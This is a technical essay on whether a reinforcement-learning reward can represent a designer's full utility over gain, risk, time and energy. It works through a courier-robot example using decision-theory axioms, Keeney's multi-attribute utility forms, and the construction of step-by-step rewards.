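# Whether a reward signal can equal a designer's full utility function over risk, return, time and energy

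## What would it mean for a reward to equal a designer's utility function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list Go, poker, the cooling of data centres and the tuning of language models among the method's larger successes.

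The designer, the person who chooses the reward, usually cares about several things at once: how much a task brings in, how uncertain that amount is, how long the task takes, and how much energy it uses. The standard way to represent such mixed preferences in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to give every outcome one number, its utility, and rank risky options by their average utility. Whether the designer can use this utility function as the agent's reward depends on what it means for the two to be equal, which isn't obvious.

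### A courier robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a town. Its state at each step consists of its location, its battery charge, and whether it is carrying a parcel. It takes an action, such as turning into a street, waiting, or plugging in at a charger. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, because traffic lights change and paths ice over. A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run.

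The usual mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the latest state and action. A fee for handing over a parcel is Markov, because the state shows whether the robot has a parcel aboard. A bonus for the third delivery of the day is history-dependent, unless the state includes a count of deliveries. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) explain that they study only Markov rewards because these are standard in the field and fit the everyday idea of what a state of affairs is worth right now, and because rewards over whole histories are hard to learn, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

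Suppose the designer's reward is 8 for each delivery (the fee in euros), minus 0.1 for each minute and minus 0.02 for each watt-hour of energy. A run that delivers one parcel in 30 minutes and uses 50 watt-hours then has a total reward of 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. Many researchers also shrink later rewards with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written $\gamma$, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step a minute, a fee of 8 that arrives 30 steps from now adds only about 5.9 to the total. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a history $\xi$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ has the total reward

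$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and a policy $\pi$ has the score $J(\pi)$, which is the expected value of $G$ when the robot follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher score.

"Return" could mean either the 8 euros that the run above brought in or its total reward of 4 (before discounting). Investors use the word for the money gained, and reinforcement-learning researchers use it for the sum of rewards. Knox lists other names for that sum in neighbouring fields: "utility" in utility theory, "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms, and cost with its sign reversed in control theory. From here on, "gain" means the money or other benefit that an outcome yields, and "total reward" means the sum of rewards.

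Return, time and energy use can all be measured from the log of a single run. Risk depends on how much outcomes vary across the runs that might have happened, so the designer's attitude to it can't be added to a run's reward as another term alongside time and energy.

### Lotteries and utilities

Decision theorists call such a range a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Here the outcomes are histories. For a given town, each policy produces a lottery over histories, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference relation over lotteries on histories, and the designer ranks policies by the lotteries they produce.

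A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the designer prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists exactly when the designer's preferences over lotteries meet four consistency conditions. The gaps between the numbers reflect the designer's attitude to risk. Suppose the designer prefers a certain 8 euros to a coin flip between nothing and 18 euros, although the flip averages 9. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 6 for 8 euros and 10 for 18 euros fit that choice, because the flip's expected utility is 5, which is less than the 6 for the certain 8 euros.

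Other numbers fit the same preferences equally well. If we double every utility and add 3, the three outcomes have utilities 3, 15 and 23, and the flip is worth 13, still less than the safe 15. In general, multiplying utilities by a positive number and adding a constant changes every expected value in the same way, so no comparison between lotteries changes. No other kind of transformation preserves every comparison. Squaring the original utilities, for example, gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps the three outcomes in order but makes the flip worth 50, more than the safe 36. The theorem, as Bowling and colleagues state it, therefore determines utilities only up to a positive multiple and an added constant, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit are related.

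Infinitely many utility functions describe the same designer, and a reward could exactly match at most one of them, so "equal" cannot mean numerically identical.

Rewards for single steps can't be rescaled as freely as the utility of a whole run. Knox points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, but that adding a constant to every step is safe only if all runs from a given state have the same length. If the courier robot's reward is -1 for each minute until it delivers, its total reward is minus the delivery time, so the quickest policy is best. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1 for each minute on the road, and the best policy is then never to deliver. Adding a constant to the utility of a whole run doesn't change which policy is best. This is one reason to keep the designer's utility function (a number per history) separate from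 the reward (a number per step), even where the two agree.

### Three meanings of "equal"

A reward can match a designer's utility function in how it ranks things, and the readings of "equal" differ in which things must be ranked the same way.

Under the weakest reading, the policy with the highest expected total reward need only be the one that the designer likes best. This is very easy to satisfy if that policy is deterministic (it never chooses at random) and stationary (it always does the same thing in the same state). Skalse and Abate show how to make any such policy optimal. In each state, the reward is 0 for the action that the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. The policy then earns a total of 0, which is the highest total possible. As Abel and colleagues note, policies that differ from it only in states the robot never reaches will tie with it, but a designer probably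 wouldn't mind.

The recipe applies only to policies that are both deterministic and stationary. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time. Some designers also want a policy that isn't stationary. For example, whether the courier should risk an icy short cut at the end of its shift may depend on what it has earned so far, and then the recipe doesn't apply as it stands. But a suitable reward always exists for the policies that most reinforcement learning methods are designed to find.

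The recipe is nearly useless, however, because it requires the designer to know the best policy already, which leaves little to learn. It also ranks only the best policy reliably and can put imperfect ones in the wrong order. Suppose the designer's favourite policy takes a safe road and delivers after 30 steps. One robot sits in the depot for those 30 steps. Another follows the safe road except for a single turn onto a frozen canal, where it breaks through the ice and the run ends. The designer would prefer the idle robot, but without discounting, the recipe gives it −30 and the drowned one −1.

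Skalse and Abate prefer a stronger reading, on which a reward matches the designer's utility function only if it ranks all policies in the same order. In a complex environment, such as robotics, training rarely finds the optimal policy. It produces an imperfect one, and which one depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect policies. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view from a textbook example, a four-by-three grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is just "reach the goal as quickly as possible", an agent that walks straight into the fire ranks the same as one that never leaves the starting square, though most people would distinguish between them.

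Skalse and Abate claim only that matching the designer's full ranking of policies is the robust way to be safe, which seems right. A partial match can be enough, because the order of two terrible policies doesn't matter if training never produces either. Abel and colleagues allow for this with weaker definitions of a task, such as a set of acceptable policies that must all score higher than the unacceptable ones. But to rely on a partial match, a designer would have to know in advance which policies training might produce, and designers seldom know this.

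On the strongest reading, the reward and the utility function must rank all lotteries over histories the same way, including lotteries that no policy in this particular town could bring about. Knox defines an aligned reward in nearly this way, as one that orders probability distributions over outcomes as the human stakeholder does. In his example, a run that succeeds has a total reward of 10, a run that idles has 0 and a run that crashes has −50, and the human agrees with that order. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected total reward of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above idling, but the human ranks it below. A vehicle that maximises this reward would therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing when the human would prefer it to idle. To fix this, the designer has to lower the reward for a crash below −90, which leaves the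 order of the three outcomes unchanged.

Whether such an error changes the ranking of policies depends on the environment. In a town without chance events, each deterministic policy leads to exactly one history, and rewards with the crash at −50 and at −200 rank those policies in the same order. If icy roads introduce chance, the two rewards can rank policies differently. A reward that ranks policies correctly in one town therefore may not rank all lotteries correctly, but one that ranks all lotteries as the designer does will rank policies correctly in any town, provided the designer judges policies by the histories they lead to.

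This reading also has a tidy mathematical form. If expected total reward ranks every lottery over histories as the designer does, then total reward is itself one of the designer's utility functions. By the uniqueness result above, it can differ from any other only by a positive multiple and a constant:

$$G(\xi) = a \cdot u(\xi) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

where $u(\xi)$ is the utility of the history $\xi$. That is about as close to "the reward equals the utility function" as the phrase can honestly get.

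### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long worked with an assumption called the reward hypothesis: whatever people mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single received number. Bowling and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, in 2004, and it appears in Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook.

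The reward hypothesis is worded loosely enough to fit any of the three readings. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that the field uses "goal" both for maximising total reward and for ordinary accomplishments like grasping a spoon. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions. Bowling and colleagues make the hypothesis precise. They start from preferences over lotteries and ask whether some Markov reward, together with some rule for discounting, always ranks policies the same way as those preferences. They conclude that one does if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a further one about time. *Illuminating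 the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled on those terms.

The claim that a reward can equal a designer's utility function is easy to confuse with the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried and some social cunning to keep others from stealing them. This hypothesis, which advocates of multi-objective methods dispute, is about where abilities come from and takes the reward as given. A courier robot could become extremely clever in pursuit of a reward that misstates what its designer wants, so the hypothesis could be true of the robot without helping the designer.

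The designer still faces two questions. The first is whether a reward can express a complete utility function over histories, one that covers gain, uncertainty, time and energy. Theorems can answer that, and the answer will depend on which attribute is at issue and how much of the past the reward may take into account. The second is whether she can supply such a function. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and co-workers on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The courier's designer would have to put a figure on every scuffed wall in town and decide how many minutes of delay each one is worth.

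## When can preferences over several attributes be put into one number?

The designer of the courier robot can use her utility function as the robot's reward only if she has one. That depends on whether her preferences meet the four conditions, or axioms, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The axioms don't refer to gain, time or energy, so she also needs multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory that covers when the utility of a whole run can be calculated from numbers for its attributes.

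### The four axioms

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) states the axioms in symbols. Let $L$, $M$ and $N$ be lotteries over runs. $L \succsim M$ means the designer likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. The lottery $pL + (1-p)N$ gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise.

Completeness requires that $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$ for every pair. Suppose one run earns 8 euros in 20 minutes and another earns 12 euros in 50. The axiom allows the designer to prefer either run or be indifferent, but not to find them impossible to compare. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* defends the axiom by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome. This argument doesn't seem quite sufficient, because a designer who chooses by tossing a coin hasn't decided what a minute is worth, and people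 do sometimes leave such comparisons open.

Transitivity requires that if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose the designer prefers the market route to the harbour route, the ring road to the market route, and the harbour route to the ring road. If the robot is about to take the harbour route, she'll pay 10 cents to switch it to the market route, 10 more to switch it to the ring road, and 10 more to switch it back to the harbour route. She has then paid 30 cents to end up where she started, and the cycle can repeat until her money runs out. One strict preference in the cycle is enough, since she would make the other two swaps for free.

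Continuity requires that whenever $L \succsim M \succsim N$, there is some probability $p$ at which the designer is indifferent between $M$ and $pL + (1-p)N$. Let $L$ be a run that earns 18 euros, $M$ a run that earns 8, and $N$ a run in which the robot knocks down a pedestrian. If she satisfies continuity, she would accept some small chance of an accident, perhaps one in a billion, for the extra 10 euros. A designer who thinks that no amount of money could justify any risk to a pedestrian rejects the axiom, and no utility function represents her preferences. This view is hard to hold consistently, because sending the robot out at all creates some risk to pedestrians, and she accepts that risk for the sake of a few deliveries.

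Independence requires that

$$L \succsim M \iff (1-p)L + pN \succsim (1-p)M + pN.$$

(The condition is trivial when $p = 1$.) Suppose there is an even chance that snow will close the town, in which case the robot stays in its depot whatever its plan. If the designer prefers the harbour route to the ring road on a clear day, the condition requires her to prefer "harbour unless it snows" to "ring road unless it snows". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify this by imagining that a coin has already decided between the two cases but nobody has seen the result. If the coin has landed on $N$, her choice makes no difference. Otherwise, she is choosing between $L$ and $M$.

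People's choices often violate independence. In a pair of problems that the economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In each problem, the two options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome ($1 million in the first problem, nothing in the second), and they differ in the same way over the remaining 11 per cent. Someone who satisfies independence ignores the shared part, so if she prefers the certain $1 million, she also prefers the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

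*Foundations of Computational Agents* attributes the pattern to a preference for certainty, and adds that a theory that describes human choices well isn't necessarily the best one for an artificial agent. A designer who notices the conflict in her own answers might reasonably revise one of them rather than build the conflict into the robot. But if she keeps both answers, the theorem doesn't apply to her preferences.

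### What the theorem delivers

A designer who satisfies the axioms has a utility function $u$ over runs, unique up to a positive multiple and an added constant. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. Any doubt about the result must therefore be about whether the axioms fit the designer.

The proof constructs the utility function from the designer's choices. Suppose the courier's best possible run earns 20 euros, takes 10 minutes and uses 20 watt-hours, and its worst earns nothing, takes 60 minutes and uses 100 watt-hours. The best run is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any run in between is the probability $p$, guaranteed to exist by continuity, at which the designer is indifferent between that run and a lottery that yields the best run with probability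 $p$ and the worst otherwise. If she is indifferent between an ordinary run (7 euros, 30 minutes, 50 watt-hours) and the lottery with $p = 0.54$, the ordinary run's utility is 0.54.

A coin flip between the ordinary run, with a utility of 0.54, and a poor run, with a utility of 0.30, shows why she then ranks lotteries by their average utility. By independence, she likes the flip just as much if she replaces each run with its equivalent lottery between the best and worst runs. The flip is therefore equivalent to a 42 per cent chance of the best run, which is the average of 54 and 30 per cent. Every lottery reduces to some chance of the best run in this way, and she prefers the lottery with the highest chance.

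The theorem proves that a utility function exists but doesn't specify it, and the axioms don't restrict its shape. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of Chris, who has 9 dollars and badly wants a toy that costs 10. Chris will happily stake all 9 dollars against someone else's one dollar on a fair coin toss, because 9 dollars are of little use to him and 10 would buy the toy. His choices satisfy the axioms even though they look reckless.

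The theorem also does not use attributes; it treats each run as a single item with a single number. If the designer counts in whole euros, minutes and watt-hours, the ranges above contain 21 × 51 × 81 = 86,751 different runs, and the construction requires her to judge almost every one separately. Even this count assumes that she cares only about gain, time and energy, so that two runs that match on all three are equally good even if the robot scuffed a wall in one of them.

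### Patterns that simplify the function

Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, set out the standard way of avoiding so many judgements. An analyst first checks whether the designer's preferences follow certain patterns, and then considers only the utility functions that fit them. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering lectures based on the book, explains three such patterns: preferential independence, utility independence and additive independence. (None of them is the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries and doesn't involve attributes.)

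Preferential independence concerns trade-offs between outcomes that are known for sure. Gain and time are preferentially independent of energy if the designer's trade-offs between gain and time don't depend on how much energy the run uses. If she would accept 10 more minutes for 1 more euro when the run uses 20 watt-hours, she must also accept that trade when it uses 100. The condition might fail if a run that uses 100 watt-hours drains the battery and ends the robot's working day, because saving 10 minutes would then matter very little.

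Gain is utility independent of time and energy if the designer's preferences between lotteries in which only gain varies don't depend on the levels of the other two. To check this, an analyst can ask the designer which certain gain is as good as a coin flip between 0 and 20 euros on a run that takes 10 minutes, then repeat the question for a run that takes 60. If she answers 7 euros both times, that supports the condition. Panchal illustrates the check with Keeney and Raiffa's case of a fire department that sends two ladder trucks to a fire. The questions are which certain arrival time for the first truck is as good as an even chance of 1 minute or 5 if the second takes 6 minutes, and whether the answer changes if the second takes 8.

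An attribute or group of attributes that is utility independent of the rest is also preferentially independent of them, because a sure outcome is a lottery with one prize. Preferential independence doesn't imply utility independence. Utility independence can hold in only one direction. For example, the designer's attitude to gambles over gain might be the same for quick and slow runs, while her attitude to gambles over delay depends on how much the customer is paying.

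Additive independence is much more demanding. It holds if the designer's preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, not on which levels occur together. A designer who wants the quick runs to be the profitable ones violates it, because she cares how gain and time are paired.

### Why the function is a sum or a product

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, uses short algebra to show what utility independence implies for two attributes. Let $u(g,t)$ be the utility of gain $g$ and time $t$, which is 0 when both are at their worst. Write $a(g)$ for the utility of gain $g$ when time is at its worst, and $b(t)$ for the utility of time $t$ when gain is at its worst.

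If gain is utility independent of time, the designer has the same preferences over gambles on gain at every $t$. By the uniqueness result, her utility for gain at one $t$ can then differ from her utility for gain at another only by a positive multiple and a constant. The same holds for time if time is utility independent of gain. So there are functions $f$ and $h$ such that

$$u(g,t) = f(t)\,a(g) + b(t) \quad\text{and}\quad u(g,t) = h(g)\,b(t) + a(g).$$

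Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{f(t)-1}{b(t)} = \frac{h(g)-1}{a(g)}.$$

The left side depends only on time and the right side only on gain, so both must equal some constant, $K$. Then $f(t) = 1 + K\,b(t)$, and

$$u(g,t) = a(g) + b(t) + K\,a(g)\,b(t).$$

The whole two-attribute function therefore comes down to one curve for gain, one curve for time and a single number for how they interact.

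Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states a similar theorem for three or more attributes. In the courier's case, it requires that trade-offs between gain and time don't depend on energy, that trade-offs between gain and energy don't depend on time, and that attitudes to gambles over gain depend on neither time nor energy. The utility function is then either additive,

$$u = \sum_i k_i u_i,$$

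or multiplicative,

$$1 + Ku = \prod_i (1 + K k_i u_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility curve for attribute $i$, scaled from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best, and $k_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. There are as many assumptions as attributes. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, argues that we can reasonably expect decision makers to judge whether the assumptions fit, because each involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a lottery over one.

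The weights determine which form applies. At the best level of everything, $u$ and every $u_i$ equal 1. The additive form then requires the weights to sum to 1, and the multiplicative form requires

$$1 + K = \prod_i (1 + K k_i),$$

which fixes $K$. If the weights sum to less than 1, $K$ is positive, and if they sum to more than 1, $K$ lies between −1 and 0.

A positive $K$ means the attributes are complements, so an improvement in one is worth more when the others are already good. A negative $K$ means they are substitutes. *Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates substitutes with a traveller who would enjoy either of two outings but not both on the same day.

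The book's example of complements is a flight and a hotel booked for the same day. Having both is worth 100, having neither is worth 20, and having only one is worth 10 or less. Neither the additive nor the multiplicative form works here. A hotel booking makes the traveller better off if she has a flight and worse off if she doesn't, so her preferences about hotels aren't utility independent of flights. Her utility function needs a separate product term, with weights that can be negative. This is easy with a few yes-or-no attributes, but the number of possible product terms doubles with each attribute added.

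### Finding the curves and the weights

The additive and multiplicative forms require the same information from the designer. For the courier, that is three curves and three weights instead of 86,751 separate judgements.

The curves come from questions about one attribute at a time. If the designer says that a guaranteed 7 euros is as good as a coin flip between 0 and 20, then $u_{\text{gain}}(7) = 0.5$. Asking about coin flips between 0 and 7 and between 7 and 20 gives the points where the curve reaches 0.25 and 0.75, and a few more answers are usually enough to draw it. The curve's bend reflects her attitude to risk in that attribute. In the fire department example, a guaranteed 4.5 minutes for the first ladder truck is as good as an even chance of 1 minute or 7. The gamble averages 4 minutes, so the respondent accepts an extra half minute to avoid the uncertainty.

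For the weights, the questions use extreme outcomes. The weight on gain is the utility of a run with the best gain and the worst of everything else. So the analyst offers the designer a choice between

- a run that certainly earns 20 euros but takes 60 minutes and uses 100 watt-hours, and
- a lottery that gives the best run on all three attributes with probability $p$ and the worst on all three otherwise.

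The $p$ at which she is indifferent is $k_{\text{gain}}$. Suppose her answers are 0.4 for gain, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for energy.

The weights can also come from trade-offs between outcomes that are certain, which helps people who find probabilities awkward. In Panchal's version of the fire department example, the analyst starts from a case where the first truck arrives in 3 minutes and the second in 8, then asks how soon the second would have to arrive to make up for the first taking 4 minutes. The answer is 5.7 minutes. This and one more answer of the same kind give weights of 0.66 for the first truck and 0.19 for the second. In the resulting function, the later the first truck is, the more it matters that the second comes soon.

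The courier's weights sum to 0.9, so the additive form is ruled out. If the independence conditions hold, the function must be multiplicative, with

$$1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)(1 + 0.3K)(1 + 0.2K).$$

Multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by $K$ leaves $0.024K^2 + 0.26K - 0.1 = 0$, and the solution above −1 is $K \approx 0.372$.

We can now compute the utility of any run. If the curves for time and energy are straight lines, the ordinary run of 7 euros, 30 minutes and 50 watt-hours scores 0.5 on gain, 0.6 on time and 0.625 on energy. The weighted sum is 0.505, and the product terms add about 0.032, for a utility of 0.54. This agrees with the 54 per cent chance the designer named when she compared the run directly with the best and worst runs. If the two numbers had been far apart, either one of her answers would have been careless or one of the independence conditions would be false.

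### A coin flip that tests the additive form

Weights that sum to 0.9 are weak evidence against an additive function, since the designer might easily have said 0.45 where she said 0.4. There is a more direct test. Ask her to choose between two coin flips:

- Flip A gives the best level of all three attributes on heads and the worst level of all three on tails.
- Flip B gives the best gain with the worst time and energy on heads, and the worst gain with the best time and energy on tails.

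In both flips, each attribute has an even chance of being at its best or its worst. The flips differ only in which levels occur together, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between them. Any additive function with weights that sum to 1 gives Flip A a utility of 0.5. It gives Flip B the same utility, because Flip B's two outcomes split the total weight between them.

With the courier designer's multiplicative function, Flip A is still worth 0.50. In Flip B, heads is worth 0.4, and tails is worth

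$$0.3 + 0.2 + 0.372 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \approx 0.522,$$

so the flip as a whole is worth about 0.461. She should prefer Flip A, and by a margin that has a concrete meaning: the chance of the all-best run in Flip A would have to fall from 50 to about 46 per cent before she became indifferent.

If her preferences meet Keeney's three conditions, this one comparison decides between the two forms. The difference between the flips is proportional to $K$, so indifference means that the additive form is correct. A preference for Flip A means that the attributes are complements. For example, she might feel that a quick, low-energy run is hardly worth having if it earns nothing. A preference for Flip B means that they are substitutes, perhaps because she mainly wants to avoid runs in which everything goes wrong. Without Keeney's conditions, indifference between these two flips would not be enough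 to establish the additive form, since she might still have a preference between flips that use intermediate levels or vary time and energy separately.

Questions about certain outcomes can't replace the test. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative form turns the product into a sum:

$$\log(1 + Ku) = \sum_i \log(1 + K k_i u_i).$$

When $K$ is positive, as it is for a designer with $K = 0.372$, the left side rises whenever $u$ does, so the sum on the right puts all runs with known outcomes in the designer's order. The sum's average can still misjudge lotteries. As Panchal notes, every utility function is also a "value function", which ranks certain outcomes, but the converse is false. A designer who tunes a sum until it ranks a set of recorded runs correctly has found a value function, but she needs a utility function in a town where icy roads and traffic lights make outcomes uncertain.

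### Weights mean nothing without ranges

In multiattribute utility theory, an attribute's weight is the value of moving it from its worst level to its best, so the weight depends on what those two levels are. Common claims like "gain matters four times as much as time" therefore have no meaning until someone specifies how much gain and how much time.

The reward in the original courier example counts each euro as 1, each minute as −0.1 and each watt-hour as −0.02. Over the ranges used here, gain can change the total by 20, time by 5 and energy by 1.6. Dividing each of these by their sum gives weights of about 0.75 for gain, 0.19 for time and 0.06 for energy, so gain seems to matter four times as much as time. If the town grows and the slowest run takes 210 minutes instead of 60, time can also change the total by 20, and the weights become about 0.48 for gain, 0.48 for time and 0.04 for energy.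 The designer's preferences haven't changed, and a minute still counts as much as 10 cents.

The opposite mistake, which is more dangerous, is to keep the old weights of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 after the range of time has grown. The same 0.19 is then spread over 200 minutes instead of 50, so the implied price of a minute drops from 10 cents to 2.5, and the robot does much less to avoid being late. The same problem arises when a programmer rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1 in the available data and then picks weights by intuition. New data can change the ranges, and therefore the trade-offs between attributes, without anyone deciding to change them.

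### When is a weighted sum good enough?

For choices under uncertainty, a sum of separate utilities is correct exactly when additive independence holds. The courier's reward also requires each of those utilities to be linear, because it subtracts a fixed amount for each minute and each watt-hour. The tenth minute of delay must then reduce utility by as much as the fiftieth, and a guaranteed 10 euros must be exactly as good as a coin flip between 0 and 20 euros.

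*Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that, under fairly general versions of the independence conditions, a utility function with no upper or lower bound must be additive, or else the designer's preferences over some attribute reverse. The two-attribute formula shows how a reversal can happen. Each unit of $a(g)$ adds $1 + K\,b(t)$ to the utility. If $K$ is 0.372 and delays can be so long that $b(t)$ falls below about −2.7, this quantity is negative, and the designer would prefer to earn less. The problem doesn't arise when the worst and best levels are fixed, so a designer who wants to use the multiplicative form should decide how bad each attribute can get and not apply the formula beyond that point.

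In most other cases the weighted sum is an approximation, and opinions differ on how good it is. *Foundations of Computational Agents* says that additive independence is often a poor assumption. Keeney's survey, which discusses the simple forms in general, says it may be reasonable to assume the conditions hold even when they don't hold exactly, or to use different additive and multiplicative functions in different regions.

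The survey's early applications offer modest support. One study fitted utility functions to twenty US Air Force pilots, who judged how safe a landing was from the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the remaining fuel. The researchers then compared the functions with each pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory. But they used a more flexible form than the multiplicative one, with eight weights for three attributes, so the study doesn't show that a plain sum would have done as well. For his doctorate, Keeney fitted a two-attribute function for the nurse who ordered blood at a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, weighing shortages against blood that went out of date. Her preferences satisfied the utility independence conditions even though she had no scientific training, which suggests that non-specialists can answer the questions too. However, this was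 only one nurse, and Keeney himself judged how well the function fitted.

We can calculate the error the approximation causes in the courier example. Suppose the designer rescales her weights to sum to 1 and uses the additive form. The robot will then value Flip B at 0.5 and prefer it to any gamble with less than a 50 per cent chance of the all-best run and the all-worst run otherwise. The designer would prefer Flip B only when that chance is below 46 per cent. In this kind of choice, the robot therefore errs only when the chance is in the narrow range between 46 and 50 per cent.

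A designer with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a much larger $K$, about 8.9, and values Flip B at only 0.24. The band widens to 24 to 50 per cent, and an additive reward would often lead the robot to choose the wrong gamble. Weights that sum to nearly 1 are therefore a good sign for an additive reward, provided the designer found them by asking about extreme outcomes rather than by forcing them to sum to 1.

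How much the error matters also depends on the policies available. If gain, time and energy vary together in much the same way under every policy the robot might learn, the product terms hardly affect which policy is best. *Foundations of Computational Agents* recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the utilities to see whether the decision changes. If the same delivery policy is best for every $K$ between 0 and 0.4, the designer doesn't need to know which of those values is right.

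## When can a utility function over whole runs be paid out step by step?

A designer whose preferences satisfy the four axioms has a utility for every run, but a reinforcement-learning agent learns from a reward after every step. She can convert the utilities into rewards with simple algebra if each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far in the run. If rewards can depend only on the latest state and action, her preferences must also meet a fifth condition, which concerns how each step affects the value of whatever follows it.

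### Paying the change in utility

Let $h$ be the history so far and $t$ the next transition, meaning what the robot observes and the action it then takes. Write $h \cdot t$ for the history with $t$ added at the end. Bowling and colleagues define a reward that pays the robot whatever the transition adds to the utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h).$$

For a run of three transitions, the total reward is

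$$[u(t_1) - u(\varepsilon)] + [u(t_1 t_2) - u(t_1)] + [u(t_1 t_2 t_3) - u(t_1 t_2)] = u(t_1 t_2 t_3) - u(\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. Each utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens in a run of any length. Since $u(\varepsilon)$ is the same for every run, total reward differs from utility only by a constant, and it ranks all lotteries over runs as the designer does.

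Under the courier designer's multiplicative function, the utility is 0.522 after 10 minutes and 20 watt-hours, with nothing earned. By minute 30 the robot has used 50 watt-hours and still has the parcel, and the utility has fallen to 0.313. If the robot is paid the change in utility, it loses 0.209 over those 20 minutes. Handing over the parcel then earns 7 euros and raises the utility to 0.537, so the robot receives 0.224.

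If the robot delivers the same parcel after 60 minutes and 100 watt-hours, the utility rises from 0 to 0.200, so the reward for the delivery is 0.200 instead of 0.224. To compute the reward here, the designer needs only to know how long the robot has been out and how much energy it has used. But the four axioms allow the utility to depend on anything in the history, such as the order of the deliveries or whether the robot scuffed a wall earlier in the day. With 20 possible transitions at each step, there are about $10^{39}$ histories of 30 steps, and the reward could be different after each one.

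The drawback of this construction, as Bowling and colleagues point out, is that the agent can't always work out the reward from its latest observation, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it at all. The reward hypothesis is trivially true if it allows such rewards.

A designer who cares only about finished runs has some freedom in assigning utilities to unfinished ones, because these cancel in each run's total reward. She could set them all to zero and give the whole utility as reward at the end. Every run's total would stay the same, though learning might be much slower. Abel and colleagues distinguish between a reward's role in defining the task and its role in leaving "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Giving all the reward at the end fully defines the task but provides no such help during the run.

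### Runs that never end

The cancellation gives the right total once the run ends, but a run may never end. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Utility versus Reward function* compares runs of a known length with runs that may go on forever. In his setup, rewards can depend on the whole history, and utilities are assigned to whole worlds, including facts the agent never observes.

For runs of a known length, Armstrong proves that rewards and utilities are equivalent. He turns a reward into a utility by adding up the rewards. To go the other way, he picks any reference policy and sets the reward at each step to the change in the expected utility of following that policy from then on. These changes telescope as before. After the last step the agent has no choices left, so it doesn't matter which reference policy he picked.

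If a run has no last step, every bounded, discounted reward still corresponds to a bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions don't correspond to any such reward. Suppose the utility is 1 if the courier robot stays in its depot for ever and 0 otherwise, and let the reference policy be to leave immediately. However long the robot has waited, it would leave on the next step under the reference policy, so the expected utility is 0 after every history. The reward is therefore always 0, even though a robot that stays for ever achieves a utility of 1.

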